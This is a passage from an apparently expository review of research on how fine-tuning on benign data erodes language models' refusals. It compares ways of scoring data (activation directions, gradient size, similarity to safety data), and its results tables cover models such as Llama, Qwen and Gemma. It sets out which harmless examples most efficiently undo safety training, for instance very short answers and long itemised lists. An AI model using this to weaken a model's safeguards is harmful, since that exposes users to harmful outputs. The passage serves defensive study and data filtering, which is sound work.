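LARF separated damaging examples from safe ones by a wide margin in all six settings. Its advantage over gradient matching was small on Llama 3 and large on Llama 3.1, where the gradient method's top Alpaca examples did less damage than random ones. Li and colleagues also compare LARF with SEAL, which trains a separate ranking model, but the SEAL figures are unusable. The 18 ASRs for SEAL's top 1,000 examples are identical to the 18 for its bottom 1,000, so one set is presumably a copy of the other.

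Higher-ranked answers also tend to be longer. The top 1,000 Alpaca answers averaged between 333 and 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and fewer than 50 for the bottom 1,000. Between 516 and 872 of the top 1,000 were written point by point, compared with 4 or 5 of the bottom 1,000. The reference answers may partly explain this. Refusals are usually short and harmful answers long, so the direction from refusing to complying is probably also a direction from short answers to long ones.

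Li and colleagues suggest that long, itemised answers are more damaging because they disrupt the model's tendency to refuse briefly. That may be right, but they do not compare LARF with a ranking by length, so it's hard to know how much the activations add beyond length. They also do not mention removing refusals from Alpaca first, as He and colleagues did, so the bottom group may look safer than it should.

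Removing high-scoring examples helped much less than the table might suggest. Li and colleagues ran nine tests, using three models and three specialised datasets, including the test on medical questions where filtering barely changed Llama 3's ASR. Across the nine tests, ASR on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, averaged 20.1% after filtering with LARF and 22.8% after removing the same number of examples at random. Task performance barely changed.

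Most of the improvement came from Magicoder, a programming dataset, where the ASR fell by 4 to 6 points on every model. On MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, it fell by less than a point. About a quarter of Magicoder's answers are written point by point, compared with under 1% of MetaMath's, which fits the suspicion that LARF partly detects layout. But layout can't explain the whole effect, because LARF also cut Qwen2.5's ASR by about 5 points on medical questions, where such answers are even rarer.

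### Removing the noise of neutral words

Most words in a harmful text are harmless, and choosing a better layer doesn't solve this problem. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for unsafe examples by comparing training data with a few unsafe target texts. The later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026), divides the tokens of such a text into critical ones, which make it unsafe, and neutral ones, such as "the" or the words of an innocent fact.

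If a method averages activations over a text's 20 tokens and only two are critical, nine-tenths of the average comes from neutral tokens. Two texts can then look alike because they share ordinary phrasing. Denoised Representation Attribution, the method in the 2026 version, reduces this noise in both the training examples and the target texts before comparing them. The paper reports significantly better results in filtering jailbreak data and detecting gender bias.

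Neither task involves finding benign data. In the jailbreak experiments, Pan and colleagues planted openly unsafe conversations among the ordinary ones in UltraChat and tested whether their method could find them. Finding these does not show that the method can find harmless examples that weaken refusals. An Alpaca answer with five tips for staying motivated has no critical tokens to isolate. Denoising might still improve the harmful reference set, but showing this would require ranking benign examples and fine-tuning models on them.

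### DataShield: measuring a shift towards compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) begin *DataShield* by measuring two directions in the activations of Llama 3 8B. One separates harmless requests from harmful ones, and the other separates complying answers from refusing ones. After benign fine-tuning, the activations for harmful requests had moved only slightly along the first direction but much further along the second, and harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart. They conclude that the fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests but is more inclined to comply with them.

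Their score therefore estimates how far each example would push the model towards compliance. They use 100 of the openly harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, each with a complying answer and a refusing one. At each layer $l$, they average the activations over the tokens of each answer. The compliance direction, $v_l$, is the mean of these averages for complying answers minus the mean for refusing answers.

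To choose a layer, they measure how cleanly this direction separates the two kinds of answer:

$$\text{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^{\top} S_l^{\text{inter}}\, v_l}{v_l^{\top}\left(S_l^{\text{inter}} + S_l^{\text{intra}}\right) v_l}.$$

$S_l^{\text{inter}}$ is the spread between the two groups, and $S_l^{\text{intra}}$ is the spread within them. The ratio is the share of the total spread along $v_l$ that comes from the difference between complying and refusing. Suppose two complying answers are at 4 and 6 along $v_l$, and two refusing answers are at −4 and −6. The spread between groups is 100, the spread within them is 4, and the ratio is 100/104, or 0.96. If the answers were at 1, 9, −1 and −9 instead, the group averages would be the same, but the ratio would fall to 100/164, or 0.61.

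This picked layer 14 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 19 for Qwen2.5, each one layer higher than LARF's choice. The difference may only be in how the layers are numbered. LARF uses the output of its chosen layer, which Li and colleagues number as the input to the next one, so in their notation LARF's activations are also numbers 14, 14 and 19. In *DataShield*, a separate paper with the same name, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) repeated LARF's search and found the same layers for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Two unrelated tests, one that disturbs the model's weights and one that only observes its activations, therefore picked almost the same layers.

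With the layer fixed and its direction $v$ scaled to length one, the score for a request $x$ is

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \left(h(y') - h(y)\right)\cdot v,$$

where $y'$ is the answer in the training data, $y$ is the answer the original model would give, and $h$ is the average activation over an answer's tokens. LARF scores where an example lies, whereas this formula scores how far the training answer departs from what the model would already have said. Generating an answer to every request is slow, however, so in practice Zhang and colleagues replace $h(y)$ with the activation at the last token of the request.

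They support this shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average shift and how compliant GPT-4 judged its answers to be. But the datasets in that check included deliberate refusals, which are easy to distinguish from compliance. Nearly every answer in Alpaca or Dolly complies, so the check doesn't show that the shortcut ranks those answers correctly.

The fine-tuning results are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the top 1,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly and tested each on three sets of harmful requests. DataShield's selection did more damage than LARF's in 16 of the 18 comparisons. They also removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest, with these results on DirectHarm4:

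| Model and data | Before | No filtering | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

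Both methods helped much more here than LARF did on specialised data, though every model trained on filtered Dolly still answered at least nearly half of the harmful requests. The experiment has no comparison with removing examples at random, so some of the benefit could come from training on less data. The figures for gradient matching are also doubtful, because the three ASRs given for Llama 3 on Dolly after gradient filtering are identical to those for Qwen2.5 on unfiltered Dolly, which looks like a copying error.

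Zhang and colleagues also ranked the data by how unsafe Llama Guard judged each example. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples ranked most unsafe gave an ASR of 82.5% on DirectHarm4, slightly above LARF's 81.5%. But the 1,000 ranked least unsafe gave 66.75%, far worse than the 37% from random data, so this text filter was no use for finding safe examples.

DataShield may succeed with its top-ranked examples partly because Dolly isn't entirely harmless. One highly ranked example explains how to fake a fever with a light bulb to skip school. Training on many requests like that could teach a model to comply fairly directly. Most of the high-risk examples seem more ordinary. On all three models, many of them are brainstorming and open-ended questions, while the low-risk examples are mostly classification and information extraction. The high-risk answers are again much longer.

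### What the scores cost to compute

An activation score needs one forward pass, which runs the example through the model's layers in order. A gradient score needs the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which carries the error signal back through the layers. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so in principle a gradient should take about three times as much computation as a set of activations. Activation methods can save more computation by stopping at the chosen layer. Gradient methods also have to produce a very large vector for each example and then compress it.

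| Measured by | Data and scoring model | LARF | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 hours, 1 GPU | 3 hours, 4 GPUs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 from Alpaca, Llama 3 8B | 0.17 hours, 1 GPU | 3.5 hours, 1 GPU |
| Wu and colleagues | 14,000 from Dolly, Gemma 2 27B | 2.2 hours | 8.4 hours |

Gradient matching took over 20 times as much GPU time as LARF in the first two comparisons, and about four times as long in the third, which gives only elapsed time. The gap depends on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues criticise LARF for the amount of compute its layer search needs, but in their comparison DataShield took half an hour, three times as long as LARF. The layer search is done once for each model. For Llama 3 it takes 84 runs over the 110 requests, or 9,240 short replies, and the timings may not include it.

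*Probe based data attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, supports the same conclusion for preference training. Goodfire trained a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) to find the preference data that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests. Removing the flagged data and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%. The probe worked better than gradient-based alternatives and used a tenth of the compute, not counting the compute needed to train it.

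### Do the scores hold for other models?

Li and colleagues describe one experiment as a test of LARF's transferability. They filtered the medical questions with LARF and fine-tuned three larger models. Compared with random removal, this barely changed the ASR on Llama 3 70B (55.75% instead of 56.5%) and Qwen2.5 32B (36% instead of 36.5%), but lowered it from 26.25% to 20.25% on Qwen2.5 72B. They do not say which model scored the data. If each model scored its own, the experiment shows only that LARF can be run on larger models. Zhang and colleagues report no transfer test for DataShield.

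The most useful evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who used LARF to score Dolly, once with a different model and once with the model they were about to train, and removed the top-scoring fifth each time. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI, a third set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Model trained | No filtering | Random removal | Scored by another model | Scored by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
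| Phi-3 Medium | 64.5% | 61.8% | 28.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.6% | 27.2% | 19.3% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.1% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.2% | 22.7% | 18.1% | 17.2% |

He and colleagues' transfer test lacked this comparison. On average, a ranking borrowed from another model gave about three-quarters of the improvement over random removal that a model's own ranking gave. The fraction was higher on HarmBench, and for Gemma 3 the borrowed ranking did better than the model's own.

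Wu and colleagues also used four models to rank the same data by risk. On average, any two models shared about two-thirds of their riskiest fifth on Alpaca and three-fifths on Dolly, compared with the one-fifth expected by chance. Yet the correlation between their full rankings was only 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. This suggests that scores computed with one model can be good enough for removing the worst examples for another, but are a poor guide to how the rest compare.

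Their own method averages the scores of three models and replaces LARF's single average for each kind of answer with a set of 16 directions. On Dolly, it reduced the HEx-PHI ASR to between 5.5% and 19.1%, lower than LARF did on any of the four models, even when each model scored its own data.

These transfer figures need replicating, because some of them are unusually uniform. When Wu and colleagues switched LARF's scoring model from Qwen2.5 to Mistral, the ASR rose by 2.9 to 3.5 points in all eight comparisons, across four models and two sets of harmful requests. Fine-tuning results usually vary much more.

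## Scoring by gradient size, without harmful examples

The methods so far all compare candidates with a reference set, and He and colleagues got quite different results when they changed the harmful examples in theirs. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference set. They argue that after safety training, ordinary examples fit the model well and harmful ones are outliers. A harmless outlier might then push the weights towards unsafe behaviour, even if it doesn't resemble anything harmful.

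Even if harmful examples are outliers, most outliers may have nothing to do with harm, since typos and wrong answers are unusual too. The idea therefore depends on what happens when models train on outliers.

### Self-influence and short answers

Guan and colleagues measure how unusual an example is by its self-influence, the dot product of its gradient with itself:

$$\text{SelfInf}(z) = \nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta) = \lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rVert^2.$$

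The score is the squared length of the gradient. It is proportional to the first-order estimate of how much a training step on an example lowers the loss on that example. The gradient tends to be larger when the model gives the answer a lower probability.

Self-influence does not depend on the gradient's direction. In the earlier toy model, the candidates at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a self-influence of 25, although training on them should have opposite effects on how likely the harmful answer is.

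Guan and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by self-influence and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 from each. These weakened the model's refusals much more than random examples did, but over 90% of them had exceptionally short answers. One Dolly example asks how many strings a violin has, and the answer is "Four". Another appears to be a test of the data-entry form, with the instruction "Test from Mike" and the response "Answer from Mike".

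Xia and colleagues found this length bias in raw dot products, and later work on data selection has found it too. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports that longer answers tend to have shorter gradients throughout a fine-tuning run. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) finds that gradient length falls roughly in proportion to $1/\log T$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, probably because longer answers contain a larger share of tokens that contribute little. On that trend, a 1,000-token answer's gradient is a third as long as a 10-token answer's, and its self-influence is a ninth as large.

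Fine-tuning on very short answers can make a model less safe even when the examples aren't selected by gradient score. When Guan and colleagues trained on 100 random examples of different lengths, those with answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more harmful and less likely to refuse. They tested this only on requests about illegal activity. Like He and colleagues, they attribute the effect to the opening tokens of a reply, which are the only tokens a very short answer trains.

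The resulting models answered in a word or two and were of little use for either harmful or harmless tasks. Training on the 100 Dolly examples with the highest self-influence lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability marked out of 10, from 5.40 to 1.58.

### How Self-Inf-N corrects for length

To find unusual examples that aren't just short, Guan and colleagues add a term for the number of tokens in the answer, $\text{len}(a)$. They call the result Self-Inf-N:

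$$\text{Score}(z) = \log(\text{SelfInf}(z)+1) + \log(\text{len}(a)+1).$$

Self-Inf-N adds 1 to an example's self-influence and to its answer length, then sums the logarithms of the two results. The stated reason for using logarithms is that self-influence would dominate if the two quantities were simply multiplied. But adding logarithms produces the same ranking as multiplying, so apart from the added 1s, Self-Inf-N ranks examples by self-influence times answer length.

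Suppose one answer has two tokens and a self-influence of 100,000, and another has 99 tokens and a self-influence of 4,000. The products are about 300,000 and 400,000, so the longer answer now ranks higher despite its much smaller gradient.

The correction favors longer answers, so it isn't equivalent to comparing answers of equal length. It would be neutral if self-influence were inversely proportional to length, but on the trend in *In Good GRACEs*, self-influence falls more slowly as length increases. A typical 1,000-token answer would then score about ten times as high as a typical 10-token one, before taking logarithms.

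The five examples that Guan and colleagues publish from the top of the Dolly ranking range from an answer that is just "Moon River" to one that copies out a passage of several hundred words. Two of the five are bulleted lists, a format that weakened refusals even when He and colleagues chose the examples at random.

### What training on 100 selected examples did

Guan and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. GPT-4 rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues. The table gives the average rating over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The model's replies averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning and 3.55 after training on openly harmful examples.

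| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 (0.08) | 1.21 (0.11) |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 (0.16) | 1.61 (0.29) |
| Top 100 by Self-Inf-N | 3.47 (0.26) | 3.71 (0.10) |
| Top 100 by gradient matching | 3.52 (0.08) | 3.40 (0.26) |

Self-Inf-N selected examples about as damaging as those from gradient matching, without using any harmful examples. Fine-tuning on its selections also left the model more capable than fine-tuning on the raw self-influence examples did, with MT-Bench scores of 3.85 on Alpaca and 3.48 on Dolly. Random examples gave 3.61 and 2.91, so the selected data was no worse than random data for general ability.

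On Dolly, the damage peaked when the training set contained the top 50 to 100 examples, then declined as lower-ranked ones were added. More examples usually mean more training steps, which would tend to increase the damage, so the decline suggests that the worst examples are near the top. It is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking. When Wang and colleagues tested the full range, damage did not fall steadily with rank in any of six settings.

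Guan and colleagues also used the examples they chose with Llama-2-7B-Chat to train Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3 8B, and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They report significant safety degradation across architectures and sizes.

That conclusion rests on comparing each model with its state before fine-tuning, and random data can also weaken refusals. The two larger Llama 2 models were trained with LoRA for ten passes instead of five, which makes the effect of the selection even harder to isolate. Guan and colleagues do give a random baseline for Qwen2, with an average rating of 1.63 after random data and 3.22 after Self-Inf-N data, but they don't state which model chose the examples for that test.

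### Keeping the examples with moderate gradients

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used gradient size to protect refusals during continual training, in which a model learns several tasks one after another. They first fine-tuned two models on three subsets of Dolly, each containing a fifth of the data (3,000 examples). One subset had the largest gradients, one had the gradients closest to the median, and one was chosen at random. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' replies to harmful requests from AdvBench.

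| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The order is the same on both models. Bach and colleagues say that training on examples with moderate gradients raised the ASR to 1.5 to 2 times the original, which fits Llama, but Qwen's ASR nearly tripled. They also shifted each trained model's weights in 100 random directions to test how easily its refusals would break. Models trained on the examples with the largest gradients were the most fragile.

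Bach and colleagues then turned this into a filter. For each batch, it discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. It then measures the gradient size of each remaining example and keeps those closest to the median, so that the model trains on a fifth of the original batch. They used the filter while training three models on Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the ASR averaged over the stages of training and three runs.

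| Model | All data | Random sample | Moderate gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients did the least damage, but average task accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate-gradient examples. Training on the moderate-gradient examples roughly matched or beat training on all the data, with accuracy of 60.9% against 59.1% on Qwen2.5, 46.4% against 46.5% on Llama and 58.1% against 54.2% on Qwen3. The filter made training take about 50% longer.

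The attack success rates (ASRs) varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points for moderate gradients on Llama. Bach and colleagues attribute this to differences between the four stages of training. The filter also beat random sampling on HarmBench, where Llama's ASR was 5.0% with the filter and 17.2% with random sampling, and its advantage remained after two changes in the order of the tasks. That advantage therefore looks fairly solid, but it is less clear that gradient size explains it, partly because the filter also removes examples with unusual losses.

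### Is gradient size just answer length?

Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples to see what large gradients had in common.

| Gradients | Average length of gradient | Average loss | Average answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
| Moderate | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| Large | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

They describe the examples with large gradients as format mismatches. The model tends to answer at length, so it assigns low probability to the one- or two-word answers in these examples, which produces a large gradient. Classification tasks made up 28.6% of this group, about twice their share of Dolly.

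So removing the examples with large gradients from Dolly mostly means removing very short answers. Gradient size seems to carry some information beyond length. On the $1/\log T$ trend, going from 202 tokens to 11.5 would only about double the gradient, but the actual difference is twelvefold. However, that trend comes from answers written by models, and the extra information may have no bearing on safety. Bach and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which is to compare their filter with one that drops short answers and needs much less compute.

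Their use of Llama Guard as the judge adds to the doubt, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it can mark very short replies as unsafe. If training on 11-token answers produced such replies, some of the 18.4% and 15.1% in the first experiment would reflect short replies more than compliance.

In other work on Dolly, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. The score they used tended to rate classification examples as low-risk and long answers as high-risk. Training Llama 3.1 on their 1,000 lowest-risk Dolly examples lowered its ASR on DirectHarm4 from 11% to 3.25%. In the other study, classification examples were common in the data that made the model less safe.

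The two groups used different training settings and test requests, which may explain some of this. Both ends of the length range may also be risky. Answers of a word or two might overwrite the opening of a refusal, while long, itemised answers might teach the model to comply in detail. Classification answers with a little more text could be safe. That would help explain why Self-Inf-N works at the top of its ranking, since multiplying gradient size by length can pick out both extremes. But neither Guan and colleagues nor Bach and colleagues compared large and small gradients among answers of the same length and format, so their results can't confirm this.

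### Separating size from direction

Bach and colleagues found that shrinking large gradients reduced the damage much less than filtering the data did. They used gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever its length exceeds a limit. On Qwen2.5, tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the ASR from 36.7% to 31.2%, and tightening it to 0.1 gave 32.4%. Their filter gave 10.2%. They conclude that the problem lies in which examples the model trains on, not in the size of the gradients as such.

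Clipping is a weak test of this, though. It normally scales down the combined gradient of a batch, so an example with a large gradient still dominates the direction of the step. Bach and colleagues also trained with a version of Adam, whose rescaling largely cancels the effect of clipping if clipping shrinks the gradient by a similar factor at every step.

They also proposed that examples with large gradients undo safety training by pulling the weights back toward their values before it. To test this, they took the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most in a given part of the model and measured the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and the direction back to the original weights. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. The largest effect they highlight in Llama's last layer was weaker, and there was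 no effect in the middle layers of either model.

These differences are small. Training steps against the gradient, so a positive cosine between the two vectors, as Bach and colleagues define them, means that training on the example moves the weights away from their original values. This result counts against their explanation, unless their code reverses a sign that their formulas do not. The models' outputs are better evidence for it. After training on examples with large gradients, both models' predictions were closer to those of the original models than after training on examples with moderate gradients.

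An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives clearer evidence that an update's direction matters more than its size. They normalise each example's update to remove its size, then score how far it points towards the weights of a deliberately harmful model and away from those of a safer one. On Qwen3 8B, the riskiest band of Dolly examples gave an ASR of 71.3% and the safest 2.6%. Without normalisation, the band ranked riskiest gave only 13.1%, less than the middle band's 41.3%. If larger updates generally did more damage, restoring their size should have improved the ranking.

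Ordinary data selection has a similar problem. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) found that tasks with short answers tended to receive the highest influence scores, yet performance on some of those tasks fell after training. A large gradient can inflate the predicted effect of training on an example even if that effect doesn't occur.

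A cleaner experiment would take examples of similar length and format and sort them by both gradient size and two-sided score. If size matters, examples with large gradients should weaken refusals even when they point away from harm, but if direction matters, examples with small gradients that point towards harm should do more damage than those. Calculating the two-sided scores of the examples that Self-Inf-N selects would take less compute and could be done first. Those examples may already point towards harm, in which case the two methods would be measuring much the same thing.

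Direction scores need a control of their own, because a harmful reference set also has a typical length and loss that could affect the ranking. *DeGMatch* (2026), which presents a method for choosing reasoning data, tests for this by replacing the reference examples with unrelated ones of matching length and loss and checking how much the ranking changes. For long reasoning examples, even random reference sets produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.75. This similarity was much weaker for ordinary instruction data, so the problem may be smaller for Alpaca and Dolly. The control would still be useful there, because if harmless reference answers of matching length and loss identified equally damaging examples, the score would not depend on resemblance to harm.

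## Comparing a whole dataset with the model's safety training data

A ranking can identify the worst examples in a dataset without showing whether the dataset as a whole is dangerous. A company that fine-tunes models for customers has to judge the whole dataset for each job. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose comparing the customer's data with the examples that taught the model to refuse. They hypothesize that the more similar the two are, the more easily fine-tuning will undo the refusals.

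This idea came from the list-format examples that He and colleagues had found. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the examples' representations in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of lists. They report that this was 15.7% more damaging than fine-tuning on the top 100 from representation matching, even though the clustering used no harmful examples. A cluster from Dolly was 16.3% more damaging. They suggest that the model overfits to such uniform data, but the clusters also share a layout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of uniformity from that of layout. A further check suggested that Llama's own training data probably didn't include these examples, so they investigated whether fine-tuning data could resemble the safety data without repeating it.

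### How the experiment varies similarity

Developers of chat models rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves. They started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat or safety training, and trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat mixed with examples of refusals. They made the refusals by pairing 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. A typical reply begins "I cannot fulfill your request", followed by a paragraph of explanation.

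They measured similarity with a version of the model trained only on the ordinary conversations, so that safety training could not affect the measurements. An example's representation $f$ is the last layer's activations at the final token of the answer, as in the representation matching of He and colleagues. The similarity between a safety example $x$ and a fine-tuning dataset $D$ is the average cosine similarity between $x$ and every example in $D$:

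$$S(x,D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\cos\big(f(x),f(z)\big).$$

The formula gives the same result as scaling all the vectors to length one, averaging the dataset's vectors, and taking the dot product of that average with the safety example's vector. This is quick to compute, but it can misrepresent a mixed dataset. Suppose half the dataset lies at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). A safety example at (1, 0) scores 0.5 even though it matches half the dataset exactly, while one at (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71 without exactly matching any of it.

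For each fine-tuning dataset, Hsiung and colleagues ranked the refusals by this score. They built three safety sets of 5,000 refusals each, using the most similar, the least similar and a random selection, then built three sets of 1,000 the same way. They trained a separate model with each safety set and then fine-tuned it on that dataset. Because there are only 7,774 refusals, the most similar 5,000 and the least similar 5,000 share 2,226 examples, which weakens the contrast between them.

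The four fine-tuning datasets were the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues had used, 100 lists from Alpaca, 52,000 Alpaca examples, and SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. Hsiung and colleagues class the lists as a harmful task because of their effect on the model, although their content is benign. They tested each model on HEx-PHI and used a classifier, BEAVER-DAM-7B, to judge the replies. The ASR here is the share of replies it judged unsafe. They repeated the experiment with Llama 2 13B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

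### How much similarity mattered

The table gives the ASR for Llama 2 7B, with the three middle columns using 5,000 refusals each.

| Fine-tuning data | No refusals | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| 100 lists | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
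| Alpaca | 55.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| SAMSum | 55.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |

The three safety sets of 5,000 examples produced almost equally safe models before fine-tuning. The model trained on the least similar refusals was 2.7 to 5 percentage points safer after fine-tuning on the three benign datasets, and slightly less safe after fine-tuning on the harmful one. None of these gaps is convincing alone. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, which would give the Alpaca and SAMSum figures a sampling error of nearly three points each.

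The results for the four models are more persuasive together than individually. This table shows how many points higher the ASR was with the most similar refusals than with the least similar ones.

| Model | Refusals | Before fine-tuning | 100 harmful | 100 lists | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
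| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The least similar refusals gave a lower ASR after fine-tuning in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The average gap was 6.5 points for the benign datasets and 4.6 for the harmful one. Hsiung and colleagues put the benefit at up to 10.33 points, but five of the gaps in their results are larger. They report a single figure for each condition and no measure of variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to produce a pattern this consistent.

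The pattern's meaning is less clear, because on three of the four models the most similar refusals worked less well even before fine-tuning. With 5,000 refusals, the average gap on those three models was 6.9 points before fine-tuning and 6.2 points after. Only the Llama 2 7B models started out equally safe, although Hsiung and colleagues describe all the starting models that way. Fine-tuning might still have weakened the refusals unequally, since gaps tend to shrink once most replies are unsafe. With 1,000 refusals, the gap widened from 4.8 points to 8.1, mostly because of the smaller Gemma.

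The Llama 2 7B results give the cleanest evidence about durability because the models started at the same level. After fine-tuning, the average gap between them was only 2.1 points with 5,000 refusals and 3.1 points with 1,000.

The most similar refusals might also simply be worse safety data. For example, they might cover a narrower range of harms, which would make the resulting model fragile whatever the customer's data looked like. Swapping the customer datasets would test this. If similarity is what matters, a model trained on refusals chosen for their resemblance to SAMSum should lose more of its safety when fine-tuned on SAMSum than on an unrelated dataset. Hsiung and colleagues had already trained the models needed for such a test, but they don't report one.

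The most similar refusals seem to be less useful than the others but still worth keeping. Training on all 7,774 refusals, including the most similar ones, gave a lower ASR than training on only the least similar 5,000 in seven of the eight comparisons on Alpaca and SAMSum. Across all eight, the ASR was 6.7 points lower on average.

Hsiung and colleagues also combined their safety sets with two existing defences on Llama 2 7B. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment adds safety examples that tie safe answers to a secret prompt. With the 5,000 most similar refusals, the ASR after Alpaca training was 44.7% with no defence, 27.7% with SafeInstr and 14.7% with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment. With the least similar refusals, it was 39.7%, 17.3% and 5.7%. Choosing the least similar refusals therefore adds to the effect of either defence, but on its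 own it lowered the ASR by only 5 percentage points.

### Why similar refusals might be easier to undo

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Hsiung and colleagues make the related argument that a model which learns to refuse from a narrow set of examples is more likely to lose that behaviour when later training data resembles those examples.

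The earlier factorisation of gradients into activations and error signals makes this more precise. Suppose one example is a refusal, the other is an ordinary answer from the customer's data, and their error signals conflict, with a dot product of −1. If their activations have a dot product of 0.9, the gradients' dot product is −0.9, and a training step on the ordinary answer makes the refusal less likely. If the activations' dot product is 0.1, the same step has a ninth of the effect.

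In this account, similar activations determine only how strongly training on one example affects the other. Whether that effect helps or hurts depends on the error signals, which depend on the answers. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data should therefore strengthen the original refusals, as SafeInstr's results suggest. *GR-SAP* (2026) also supports this. It has the model generate safety examples as a substitute for its original safety data, and using them during fine-tuning preserved safety about as well as using the original data.

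Hsiung and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this explanation remains untested. The activations they used also suit it poorly, because they come from the end of an answer, while whether a model refuses is mostly determined at the start. Other proposed causes don't involve similarity. Wang and colleagues mention elasticity, in which a model quickly reverts to its earlier behavior during fine-tuning because its original training data far outweighs its safety data.

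### Why this doesn't contradict similarity to harmful examples

He and colleagues also compare data with refusals, but their two-sided score treats resemblance to a refusal as a sign of safety, whereas Hsiung and colleagues treat it as a sign of risk. Both can be right because He and colleagues compare gradients, while Hsiung and colleagues compare activations. A candidate's activations can match a refusal's while its gradient points the opposite way from the refusal's, and both methods would then rate it as risky.

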